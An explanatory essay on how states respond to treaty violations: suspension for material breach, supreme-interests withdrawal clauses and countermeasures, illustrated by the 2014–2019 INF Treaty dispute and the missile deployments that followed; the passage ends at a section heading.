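# Suspension for Material Breach and Withdrawal Clauses as Legal Responses to Treaty Violations

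## The two legal routes and how each works

When one party violates a treaty, another party has two main legal ways out of its own obligations. It can invoke a material breach, a violation serious enough that the general law of treaties accepts it as a ground for suspending or ending the agreement. Or it can use the treaty's withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after giving notice, usually without any finding that someone broke the rules. Suppose two rival states have agreed to give up a class of missile, and one learns that the other has test-flown a banned model. Either route may leave it free to build the missile itself, but invoking a material breach requires it to make a specific accusation and give the other state a chance to answer, while the withdrawal clause lets it leave without proving that the test happened.

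The rules for both routes come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, apply and end treaties and has been in force since 1980. Under Article 42, a state may terminate, leave or suspend a treaty only under that treaty's own provisions or the Convention's. Article 54 covers departure under the treaty's own terms and also lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all consent. Article 60 covers breach. A state has no separate right to leave because another party violated the treaty. In its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the basis for the Convention, the International Law Commission agreed that even a grave breach does not end a treaty by itself, and that a state may not simply allege a violation and declare the treaty over. Both sides remain bound until the injured party takes one of the legal steps open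 to it.

### What counts as a material breach

Article 60(3) recognises two kinds of material breach. One is a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, as when a government announces, without legal grounds, that it no longer considers itself bound. The other is the violation of a provision essential to accomplishing the treaty's object or purpose.

The drafters disagreed over how high to set this bar. Gerald Fitzmaurice set it very high in his 1957 report to the Commission, which required a "fundamental breach", one that went to the root of the treaty relationship and amounted to a denial of the obligation. The breach also had to destroy the treaty's value for the other party, remove all confidence that the violator would perform, or defeat the treaty's purposes. In *Second report on the law of treaties*, his successor as rapporteur, Waldock (1963), shared the worry about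 abuse but thought this definition went too far. He preferred the word "material", because "fundamental" might suggest that only a violation touching a treaty's central purpose could count. A provision on a secondary subject can still be decisive for a state's consent. Waldock's example was a clause on compulsory arbitration. A state may have signed only because disputes would go to an arbitrator, and if the other party then refuses to arbitrate, the state has lost its reason for consenting.

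The International Law Commission adopted both the word and the reasoning. By that reasoning, a party that bars inspectors from a missile plant could commit a material breach without building any missiles, if inspection was essential to making the limits work.

It is less clear how serious a violation of an essential provision must be to count as a material breach. Waldock's draft required a breach so substantial that it amounted to setting the provision aside, but the final definition depends on the importance of the provision and does not mention the size of the violation. Chatinakrob (2018), in *Material Breach and its Exception*, reports the jurist Federica Paddeu's observation that the text fixes no degree, and concludes from the commentaries that a trivial violation of an essential provision may not be a material breach. Ceylon's delegate told a United Nations committee in 1967 that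 it would often be hard to determine whether a breach was material, according to a record published by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO). For example, if a treaty bans a missile outright, the ban is easily classed as an essential provision, but it is harder to decide whether a single test flight is a serious enough violation.

### Who may respond, and how far

If one party to a treaty between two states commits a material breach, the other may invoke the breach as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. Termination ends the treaty, while suspension is a temporary release that leaves it in existence. The International Law Commission chose the word "invoke" to underline that the injured state has no right to declare the treaty terminated on its own authority. If the accused state denies the facts, or denies that they amount to a material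 breach, the two states have a dispute that they must try to settle peacefully.

Treaties among many states need more machinery, since an innocent party owes its obligations to other innocent parties as well as to the violator. Article 60 provides for three situations:

- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty. They can do so only between themselves and the violator, or for everyone.
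- A party "specially affected" by the breach may suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, between itself and the violator. Chatinakrob, drawing on the jurist Bruno Simma, gives multilateral conventions on diplomats and consuls as one example. If one state mistreats another's envoys, the harm falls on the sending state in particular.
- Any innocent party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, towards all the others, if the treaty is of such a kind that a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position as to further performance.

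The last rule exists because of disarmament treaties. If three states have given up a weapon and one secretly rearms, each of the other two could in theory suspend its obligations towards the violator alone. But if either rearmed in response, it would also break its promise to the third state, which has done nothing wrong. The International Law Commission gave disarmament treaties as its example and concluded that in such cases a party must be able to suspend its obligations towards all parties without first obtaining the others' agreement.

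This right covers only suspension. Waldock's 1963 draft would also have let an innocent party withdraw if the breach frustrated the treaty's purpose for everyone. The Commission dropped that in 1966, reasoning that the remaining parties have interests of their own and that suspension normally protects the injured state well enough. As a result, no single party to a multilateral treaty can use another's breach to leave permanently under Article 60. It needs the agreement of every other innocent party, or it has to use the withdrawal clause.

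Two further paragraphs limit the scheme. The first, paragraph 4, preserves any provision in the treaty itself that applies in the event of a breach, so negotiators can write their own consequences to apply alongside or in place of the general ones. Waldock had in mind the charters of international organizations, many of which let the members suspend a defaulting state's voting rights or membership. He wanted the organization's competent organ to decide such questions, rather than individual members acting alone.

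Under the humanitarian exception in paragraph 5, a state may not answer a breach by suspending or terminating provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, especially bans on reprisals against protected persons. Switzerland proposed the paragraph at the Vienna conference with the Geneva Conventions and the treaties on refugees, slavery and genocide in mind, as Chatinakrob recounts. The people these treaties protect did not commit the breach and should not lose their protection because of it. Lawyers still disagree about which human rights treaties the exception covers. It would ordinarily not cover a limit on missile numbers, which creates obligations between governments and gives individuals no protected status.

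A state can also lose the right to invoke a breach. Under Article 45 of the Convention, this happens if the state learns of the facts and then agrees that the treaty remains in force, or behaves as though it accepts that. Waldock wanted a rule of this kind because a government might otherwise carry on as if nothing had happened, then invoke the breach much later when it wanted to leave for other reasons. Article 45 does not apply to a right of withdrawal that the treaty itself grants.

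### The procedure for a breach claim

The drafters distrusted breach claims because of the historical record. Waldock found that in most past cases the denouncing state had already decided to end the treaty for other reasons, and alleged a violation mainly as a respectable pretext. Some jurists stressed that international law has few means of enforcement and that the injured party needs the right to terminate as a sanction. Others feared that states would seize on trivial or invented violations. Fitzmaurice, who shared this fear, would have barred a state from terminating unless it had first offered to send a contested case to an independent tribunal and the other side had declined or never replied.

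The procedure adopted in Article 65 is milder. A party that invokes a breach must notify the other parties in writing, stating what it proposes to do with the treaty and why. It must then normally wait at least three months, though the Convention allows a shorter period in cases of "special urgency", a phrase it does not define. If no party objects within that period, the state may carry out the measure by sending the other parties a formal instrument. Under Article 68, the state can revoke its notification at any time before it takes effect.

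If another party objects, as an accused state almost certainly will, the parties must seek a solution by the peaceful means in Article 33 of the United Nations Charter, which include negotiation, mediation, arbitration and recourse to a court. If they find no solution within twelve months, Article 66 lets any party to the dispute ask the United Nations Secretary-General to set up a conciliation commission. Each side appoints two conciliators within 60 days, the four choose a chairman within another 60, and the commission reports within twelve months of being formed. A dispute that used all of this time would produce a non-binding report about 28 months after the objection. The Convention gives either side a right to go to the International Court of Justice only in disputes over peremptory norms, the few rules of international law from which no treaty may depart, so this right does not cover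 an ordinary breach claim.

Some members of the International Law Commission had pressed for compulsory adjudication by the Court. Others replied that governments had not accepted this even in the conventions on the law of the sea and on diplomatic relations, and that proposing it would be unrealistic. The Commission acknowledged that, under the compromise it reached, if the parties remained deadlocked after trying peaceful means, each government would have to assess the situation for itself and act as good faith required. The procedure can therefore slow a breach claim and force the claiming state to give reasons, but it cannot guarantee that anyone with authority will decide whether the breach occurred. Lawyers also dispute whether Article 65 binds states that never joined the Convention, such as the United States.

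### What survives suspension or termination

While a treaty is suspended, Article 72 releases the parties concerned from performing it in their relations with each other, but otherwise leaves their legal relations under the treaty unchanged. They must also refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. This duty is hard to reconcile with suspending an arms control treaty. A state that suspends a missile ban presumably does so to build missiles, and deploying them makes it harder for either side to resume the old limits.

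Under Article 70, termination releases the parties from further performance of the treaty. It does not affect the rights, obligations and legal situations that arose while the treaty was in operation, and the same is true when one state withdraws from a multilateral treaty. Under Article 43, a state that leaves a treaty is still bound by any obligations it has under general international law independently of the treaty.

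A state that violates a treaty remains liable for the breach even after the treaty ends. The International Law Commission noted that an injured state can still claim reparation if it terminates or suspends the treaty. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* adds that a state that gives notice of withdrawal must keep performing its obligations until the notice expires, and remains responsible afterwards for any earlier violations. In practice, however, establishing who broke the treaty requires a forum where the question can be raised, and the treaty's own inspection and consultation bodies may have disappeared along with its obligations.

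### The supreme-interests clause

Waldock expected Article 60 to matter less than its long drafting would suggest. He wrote that many modern treaties ran for short periods or let a party leave on notice, and that in these cases the injured state would usually have a "simple and uncontroversial" way to end the treaty. Helfer reports a 2010 study of 142 agreements sampled from the United Nations Treaty Series, in which 60 per cent had an exit clause, although more than half of the security agreements had none. Most exit clauses don't require a state to give reasons for leaving. The usual notice of withdrawal is a letter of two or three paragraphs naming the treaty and the date of departure.

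A treaty without a withdrawal clause is much harder to leave. Article 56 presumes that no party may withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then a state must give twelve months' notice. Waldock's 1963 draft listed disarmament treaties among those that would continue indefinitely if the text did not provide for withdrawal. Arms control negotiators have therefore tended to include a withdrawal clause that requires more than ordinary notice.

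The model withdrawal clause comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Article IV, printed in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, gives the treaty unlimited duration. Each party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its country's supreme interests. It must give all the other parties three months' notice but does not have to explain its decision.

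The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them, took over this text and added that the departing state must also notify the United Nations Security Council and include a statement of the extraordinary events in its notice. In *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the wording's origins and show that most of its phrases were compromises.

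The reference to sovereignty came from a dispute over whether the treaty needed a withdrawal clause. The Soviet Union held that sovereignty always entitles a state to leave a treaty, and feared that a withdrawal clause might imply the opposite. The United States insisted on a clause, saying that the Senate would not approve the treaty without one. The final text affirms the sovereign right to withdraw and attaches conditions to it.

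The superpowers deliberately left "extraordinary events" undefined because neither wanted to fix the term's boundaries in advance. In the test ban talks, negotiators had discussed three sorts of event: a party's failure to fulfil its obligations, nuclear explosions by a non-party that endangered a party's security, and nuclear explosions of unknown origin. The phrase about the treaty's subject matter let them cover states outside the treaty, China above all, without naming them. During the later NPT talks, American officials again emphasized violations by other parties, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk added the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war. A violation is thus among the central cases for which negotiators designed the clause. Nielsen and Simpson observe that the wording allows a party to respond to another's violation by withdrawing, when it might otherwise have invoked suspension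 or termination under treaty law.

Other governments tried to raise or lower the threshold for withdrawal. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only after an actual failure to observe the treaty or a third state's supply of nuclear weapons to another state, and to deny the withdrawing state absolute discretion. Brazil would have allowed withdrawal over circumstances that "may affect" a state's supreme interests, and Nigeria over developments likely to jeopardize its national interests. None of these proposals entered the text, which requires that events have already jeopardized supreme interests. Romania tried to delete the duty to state reasons, arguing that the content of a notice was the withdrawing government's own business.

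Later treaties kept the pattern with small changes. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the two countries' medium-range ground-launched missiles. Both require a withdrawing state to give six months' notice and include a statement of the extraordinary events. The state remains bound by the treaty during the notice period.

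The words "if it decides" determine whether anyone can contest the decision. On one reading, associated with Abram Chayes, the State Department's Legal Adviser under President Kennedy, the withdrawing state alone judges whether the conditions exist. Helfer, who refers readers to Chayes's 1972 article on arms control agreements, similarly writes that these treaties require a state to explain its withdrawal but usually let it decide whether the facts justify one. As Legal Adviser, Chayes had also argued that a breach by one party to a treaty of mutual restraint, such as the test ban, entitles any other party to withdraw. On that view, a state facing a violation hardly needed the clause, which mainly lets it leave without arguing over whether the violation took place.

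Some writers reply that a state's power to decide for itself has limits. Cohn's *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* (1989) relies on the jurist Egon Schwelb, who accepted that each party interprets the clause for itself but argued that it must do so in good faith. Schwelb argued that the parties cannot have meant to replace the rule that treaties bind with an unrestricted right to leave. Nielsen and Simpson cite the treaty lawyer Anthony Aust, who argued that a state that has to describe the extraordinary events must at least have grounds for its decision. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) call the right to withdraw from the NPT qualified. The article *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* places the limit outside the clause, in the Security Council's power under the Charter to act against a withdrawal that could threaten international peace.

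The two sides are closer than they sound. Schwelb did not dispute that the leaving state makes the decision, and nobody on the good-faith side has claimed that the clause gives anyone else the power to judge it. They disagree over whether other governments may treat a dishonest withdrawal as unlawful or only as unwelcome. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review and judge the grounds but has no veto. Experience so far favours the sceptics. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, examined the first two withdrawals under such clauses, by the United States in 2002 and North Korea in 2003, and found neither state's explanation persuasive. The duty to explain restrained neither state, and neither suffered negative consequences. Ahlström also points out that a state which uses the clause still formally keeps its word, because the parties agreed to allow exit.

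A state need not choose between the withdrawal clause and Article 60. Soviet negotiators had worried that a special exit clause would imply there was no other way out, but Nielsen and Simpson quote the jurist Natalino Ronzitti's more recent view that such clauses leave the other grounds for termination in place. A state can therefore suspend for breach and give notice of withdrawal on the same day.

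### Countermeasures

A state that wants to keep the treaty intact and bring the violator back into compliance has a third option, the countermeasure. This is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as withholding something the state owes, but that the law excuses because its purpose is to make a violating state comply. *Countermeasures* (2001), a chapter of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, sets out the rules. The Commission distinguished countermeasures sharply from suspension under Article 60, which pauses the obligation itself, so the state breaches nothing by not performing it. Under a countermeasure, the obligation continues, and the state's failure to perform it is excused only until the violator complies.

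Countermeasures are in one respect easier to use than Article 60, because a state can take them in response to any internationally wrongful act that injures it, not only a material breach. They also need not involve the treaty that was breached. A state could respond to the missile test by withholding rights it owes under an aviation agreement, although a response in the same field more easily meets the requirement that countermeasures be proportionate to the injury. A proportionate response need not be equal to the injury. In a 1978 arbitration over air services, France had refused to let an American airline change aircraft size in London on its way from the US west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal held that this was not clearly disproportionate, given the principle at stake.

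Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must demand compliance and offer to negotiate. As far as possible, it should choose reversible measures, and it must lift them once the violator has stopped and made reparation. It may not use force, set aside fundamental human rights, or ignore a dispute procedure that binds both states. A treaty can also exclude countermeasures or require prior authorization for them, as the World Trade Organization's rules do. If the state misjudged the facts and no violation occurred, its countermeasure is itself a violation.

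The greatest obstacle to using countermeasures in multilateral arms control is that they excuse a state only towards the violator. If one party to a three-way missile ban cheats and a second rearms in response, the second still wrongs the innocent third party. The same difficulty led the drafters of Article 60 to create a general right of suspension for disarmament treaties.

| | Suspension or termination for material breach | Withdrawal under a supreme-interests clause | Countermeasure |
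|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof required** | A material breach, which the accused state may contest | No proof of a violation; the state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests and, in treaties since 1968, usually describes them | An actual wrongful act; a state that is mistaken becomes liable itself |
| **Who may act** | Bilateral treaty: the other party. Multilateral treaty: all other parties together, or, for suspension only, a specially affected party or any party to a treaty of the disarmament type | Any party | The injured state |
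| **Waiting time** | Normally three months from notice; an objection opens a longer search for a settlement | Three months in the test ban treaty and the NPT; six in the 1972 and 1987 missile treaties | No fixed period; a demand and an offer to negotiate are required |
| **Scope** | All or part of the treaty that the other party breached | The whole treaty, unless it provides otherwise | Obligations owed to the violator under the same or another agreement, in proportion to the injury |
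| **Reversibility** | Suspension can end and the treaty resume; termination is final | The state can revoke its notice until it takes effect; afterwards it would have to rejoin, or negotiate a new treaty | Reversible as far as possible; ends when the violator complies |
| **Openness to review** | Other parties may object; non-binding conciliation is available after twelve months; a court decides only if the parties have accepted its jurisdiction | The clause names no judge; other governments may dispute good faith, and the Security Council may respond to a threat to peace | A court or tribunal with jurisdiction can later hold the measure unlawful |

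## The INF Treaty dispute from accusation to withdrawal, 2014 to 2019

On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, citing a material breach by Russia, and gave six months' notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause. It had been publicly accusing Russia of violating the treaty for four and a half years. Russia had denied this and made three accusations of its own. No neutral body ever examined either side's accusations.

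### What the treaty banned and how the parties checked

The INF Treaty ended a missile contest in Europe. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach most NATO countries but not the United States. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in five European countries while also seeking negotiations. The treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and never to possess, produce or flight-test such missiles again. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

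Much of the later argument concerned the treaty's detailed rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. If one missile of a type was intermediate-range, the treaty treated all missiles of that type as intermediate-range. Likewise, once a party had tested a launcher with a banned missile, the ban covered every launcher of that type. A cruise missile's range was the greatest distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, regardless of how far it flew in a test. Since ship- and air-launched missiles were legal, a party could test them on land, provided it fired them from a fixed launcher that was used only for testing and was distinguishable from operational launchers.

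Each side checked compliance mainly with its own satellites and other remote sensors. The treaty also introduced the most intrusive inspections the two countries had yet accepted. They exchanged detailed data, let inspectors visit listed plants, bases and storage sites, some at short notice, and kept monitors outside one missile assembly plant in each other's territory. Inspectors had no right to go anywhere else. The ban had no end date, but these arrangements ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, so neither country could send inspectors when American suspicions arose a few years later. Gray and Costlow (2018), in *Time to Withdraw from the INF Treaty*, write that the United States apparently made no real effort to extend the arrangements because the treaty seemed to be working well.

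### The American case about the 9M729

According to the United States, Russia began developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in the mid-2000s and was testing it by 2008. American officials took years to conclude that Russia was violating the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, an Under Secretary of State, told Congress in 2015 that they at first could not tell whether the missile was meant for ships, aircraft or land, and only a land-based missile would have been illegal. The Obama administration mentioned its concerns to Congress in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO in January 2014. In July 2014 the State Department's annual compliance report declared Russia in violation, but did not name the missile or cite any evidence.

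Outside experts spent the next three years guessing which missile the United States meant. Some suspected the R-500, a cruise missile fired from the short-range Iskander launcher. Others suspected the RS-26 ballistic missile, or a naval missile that Russia had tested on land from a type of launcher the treaty did not allow. American officials eventually ruled out the R-500 and the RS-26. They also said that they had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, Russia's internal designation for the launcher vehicle and the names of the companies involved. Russia kept replying that it had too little information to identify the missile.

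Meanwhile Russia put the missile into service. Press reports dated the first deployment to December 2016, and General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the deployment to Congress in March 2017. Christopher Ford of the National Security Council first made the missile's Russian name public in a speech on 29 November 2017, recorded in the think tank CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

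A full explanation came a year later, in late November 2018, when Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, briefed reporters. His office published the statement as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. Coats described two sets of tests at the same site. Russia fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 kilometres. Each set looked legal on its own, because the long flights could have been tests of a naval missile under development and the short ones tests of a permitted land missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could reach a banned range from a mobile launcher on land.

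The case therefore rests on the claim that the missile was the same in both sets of tests, and the United States has never published its proof of that. According to The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018), proving it would presumably take advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. Releasing such material could show Russia how the United States had collected it, and Coats complained that Russia was requesting more information in order to find that out. The United States reportedly shared some of the intelligence with its allies, who came to accept the finding. Coats also said that Russia had refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher, which an innocent party could have explained. The case is detailed and plausible, but in 2019 outsiders could not check its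 central claim.

### Russia's denial and the January 2019 display

Russia denied that the missile existed until November 2017, when Ford named it. Russia then acknowledged the 9M729 but said that its range was legal. A year later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov described it as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M system and said that its longest test flight, on 18 September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres. Even if that figure is right, it does not disprove the American charge, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it could fly before running out of fuel, and a test flight can be shorter than that.

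American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019 in a last attempt to settle the dispute. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range. In exchange, the United States would demonstrate that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, argued that inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could fly.

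Russia went ahead with a display for foreign military attachés and the press on 23 January. *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement* (2019), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), notes that the audience saw launchers, launch canisters and drawings, but not the missile. Russian officers said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older, permitted missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length added no range. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away, calling the event a publicity exercise.

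The American objection was fair when applied to a closed canister. But Thompson's argument ruled out any inspection, however thorough, so Russia could clear itself only by destroying a missile that it said was legal. Jon Huntsman, the American ambassador in Moscow, defended this hard line by pointing to the years of diplomacy before it. In *A Forced Decision*, Huntsman (2019) counts more than thirty times that the United States had raised the matter, and six meetings of technical experts.

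### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia accused the United States of three violations. It had raised at least one of them for years, but it pressed them much harder after the 2014 finding, which suggests that they were partly meant to divert attention from that finding. The Pentagon's own compliance reviews cleared all three programmes.

One charge concerned the target missiles that the United States fires to test its missile defences. Some, such as the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew around 1,000 kilometres. The United States gave a good answer based on the treaty's wording, which covered only missiles that a party had flight-tested or deployed to deliver weapons. The targets had never carried a warhead, and the treaty expressly allowed the use of old booster stages for research.

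Armed drones are a harder case. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered weapons and had the prohibited range. Some American drones could fly that far while carrying weapons. The United States answered that a drone has a remote pilot, takes off and lands like an aircraft, and returns to base after releasing its weapons, whereas a cruise missile destroys itself. The distinction is sensible, but the treaty's definition does not exclude vehicles that return.

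Russia's most serious charge concerned the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use for both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. In May 2016 the United States declared a missile defence site in Romania operational. It had installed Mk-41 launchers on land there and was planning a second site in Poland. Russia argued that the treaty banned these land-based launchers because they could fire Tomahawks. The State Department replied that the land version shared some structural parts with the naval one but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a cruise missile.

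The Congressional Research Service agrees with the American reading of the text, because the treaty banned only launchers for *ground-launched* cruise missiles and nobody had fired one from these sites. It concedes that the definitions are somewhat circular, since a missile counts as ground-launched once it has left a launcher on the ground. It also notes that the treaty did not require the land launchers to look different from those on ships, although other arms control agreements would have. The United States was therefore asking Russia to believe an American description of the equipment inside a launcher, much as Russia was asking the United States to believe a Russian description of what was inside a missile.

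### The Special Verification Commission

The treaty had a forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission. Under Article XIII, either side could call a meeting to resolve compliance questions or agree on measures to make the treaty work better, and the other side had to attend. The commission had not met since 2003. The United States called a session in October 2016, more than two years after its public accusation, and delegations met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also took part because, like Russia, they had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union.

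In its account of that meeting, *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016), the U.S. State Department said only that the five delegations discussed compliance. When Reif asked for more, an official replied that the department had nothing to announce except that the meeting had happened (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*). A second session followed on 12–14 December 2017, two weeks after Ford named the missile. The participants agreed that the treaty still played an important role and that they would work to preserve it. According to some reports, Russia continued to deny that it had tested the 9M729 to a banned range.

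The commission settled nothing because it could act only by agreement. Its members were the parties' own delegations, so it had no independent investigators to establish the facts and no one to rule on them, and the inspections that might have supplied evidence had ended in 2001. In the process the Congressional Research Service describes, the United States would have given Russia a list of suspicious tests, Russia would have shared its flight data, and the two sides would have tried to agree on what had happened or tighten the definitions for the future. But Russia would first have had to admit that there was something to explain. Gray and Costlow doubt that more talks could have helped, because in their view Russia's leaders knew what they had built. If they are right, a forum for clearing up misunderstandings was unsuited to the dispute.

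### From "violation" to "material breach"

For four years the United States spoke of a "violation" and said it wanted Russia to return to compliance. In December 2017 the Trump administration added pressure by starting research on an American ground-launched missile and announcing economic measures against the entities involved in making the Russian one. The treaty allowed the research as long as no one built or tested the missile. The administration promised to end both the research and the economic measures if Russia complied. Congress then required the President to determine formally whether Russia was in material breach, and stated its own opinion that Russia was.

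President Trump abruptly changed American policy on 20 October 2018 by announcing that the United States would leave the treaty. The announcement reportedly dismayed European allies. Earlier that month Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's Secretary General, had said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment". The allies' position then hardened, and on 4 December their foreign ministers declared that the 9M729 violated the treaty and that they strongly supported the American finding of material breach.

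Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that finding the same day. He said the United States would suspend its obligations and give notice of withdrawal unless Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance within 60 days. In the meantime, the United States would not test, produce or deploy any banned missile. The Geneva meeting and the Russian display took place within those 60 days and changed neither side's position.

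The deadline expired on 2 February 2019. Statements from that weekend, collected in *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), show that the United States suspended its obligations immediately under customary international law and gave notice of withdrawal under Article XV of the treaty. Suspension allowed it to test banned missiles without waiting six months for the withdrawal to take effect. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation on the same day, promised a "symmetrical" response and backed the development of a new land-based hypersonic missile. The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed the treaty's collapse entirely on Washington.

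Huntsman wrote that the United States "would be prepared to consider" revoking its notice if Russia complied, but did not promise to do so. NATO's defence ministers appealed to Russia again in June and said that the alliance did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Russia kept its missiles, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

Europeans accepted the outcome without welcoming it. Angela Merkel, then German Chancellor, called the collapse unavoidable after years of Russian violations. But she complained that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed essentially for Europe and left the Europeans "sitting there".

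#### The concern about China

In his October 2018 announcement, Trump cited China as a second reason for leaving, since it had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles that the United States had given up. PISM reports that the prevailing view within the administration was that the treaty held the United States back, especially in countering China. The formal notice of February 2019, however, attributed the "extraordinary events" to Russia's noncompliance alone. It is hard to say whether Russian compliance would have saved the treaty, since it would not have addressed the concern about China.

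Russia had made the same complaint earlier. In 2007 its former defence minister Sergei Ivanov told the American defence secretary Robert Gates that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with the kinds of missiles it banned. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined, and China still opposed it in 2019.

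Russia could have openly withdrawn under the treaty's withdrawal clause at any point in those years, but that would have freed both countries at the same time. According to Coats, Russia wanted to keep the United States bound while quietly building a force of its own.

### Missiles after the treaty

In 2019 Putin announced that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO countries rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The United States had told its allies of four battalions, and analysts at the Federation of American Scientists later thought there might be a fifth. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, describes later attempts to save the proposal. In October 2020 Putin suggested mutual inspections. Americans would check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad,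 Russia's territory on the Baltic, and Russians would inspect the launchers in Romania and Poland. The United States showed interest in talks on missile limits in January 2022, then broke them off when Russia invaded Ukraine.

By then the United States was testing missiles of its own. In October 2021 the army fired its new Precision Strike Missile beyond 499 kilometres, its original design limit. The missile is fired from the army's HIMARS rocket launcher, and Russia later observed that, under the old rule on types, this test would have put every HIMARS launcher under the ban. The army also developed Typhon, a ground-based system that fires Tomahawks. It took Typhon to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. That month it also sent Australia its Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, in that weapon's first deployment abroad.

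Typhon fires cruise missiles from land using a variant of the Mk-41, the launcher at the centre of Russia's most serious counter-charge. This makes Russia's worry easier to understand, although it does not prove that the launchers in Romania could do the same, because Typhon has the supporting equipment that the United States said the Romanian site lacked.

Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025, citing the American deployments. It had already used a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine in November 2024, and Putin said in August 2025 that serial production had begun. *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of specialists' posts on Arms Control Wonk, quotes Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying in December 2025 that the transfer of Oreshnik missiles to Belarus was nearly complete.

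Russia has also used the 9M729 in combat. According to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a senior Ukrainian official said Russia had fired it at Ukraine 23 times between August and October 2025 and twice in 2022, and that one missile had flown 1,200 kilometres, more than twice the range Russia had claimed. The official was unnamed, Ukraine is at war with Russia, and Russia could have modified the missile since 2019. The report still supports the American finding with evidence that does not depend on the secret test data.

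American plans to station missiles in Europe have meanwhile shrunk. In July 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would station Typhon in Germany until European countries had developed their own missiles. Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had effectively shelved the plan by May 2026. Pentagon officials reportedly worried that the deployment would provoke Russia (n-tv, *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?*, 2026). Germany has asked to buy the system instead, but its first Tomahawk is expected to arrive in 2031, according to internal documents cited in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026). European countries are also building their own long-range missiles, most of them due from 2027, according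 to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026).

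## Why the United States both suspended and withdrew from the INF Treaty

On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It isn't obvious why it needed to do both, since it could have kept the treaty suspended for as long as Russia was in breach, and suspending gained it only six months if it was leaving anyway. Part of the explanation is that suspension freed the United States immediately, but only while Russia remained in breach, and it rested on an accusation that Russia denied. Withdrawal took longer, but it was permanent and required no finding of breach. According to one legal analysis, withdrawal was also the only way the United States could end the treaty on its own, an argument that depends on who the treaty's parties were after the Soviet Union broke up.

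### The choice of words in 2014 and 2018

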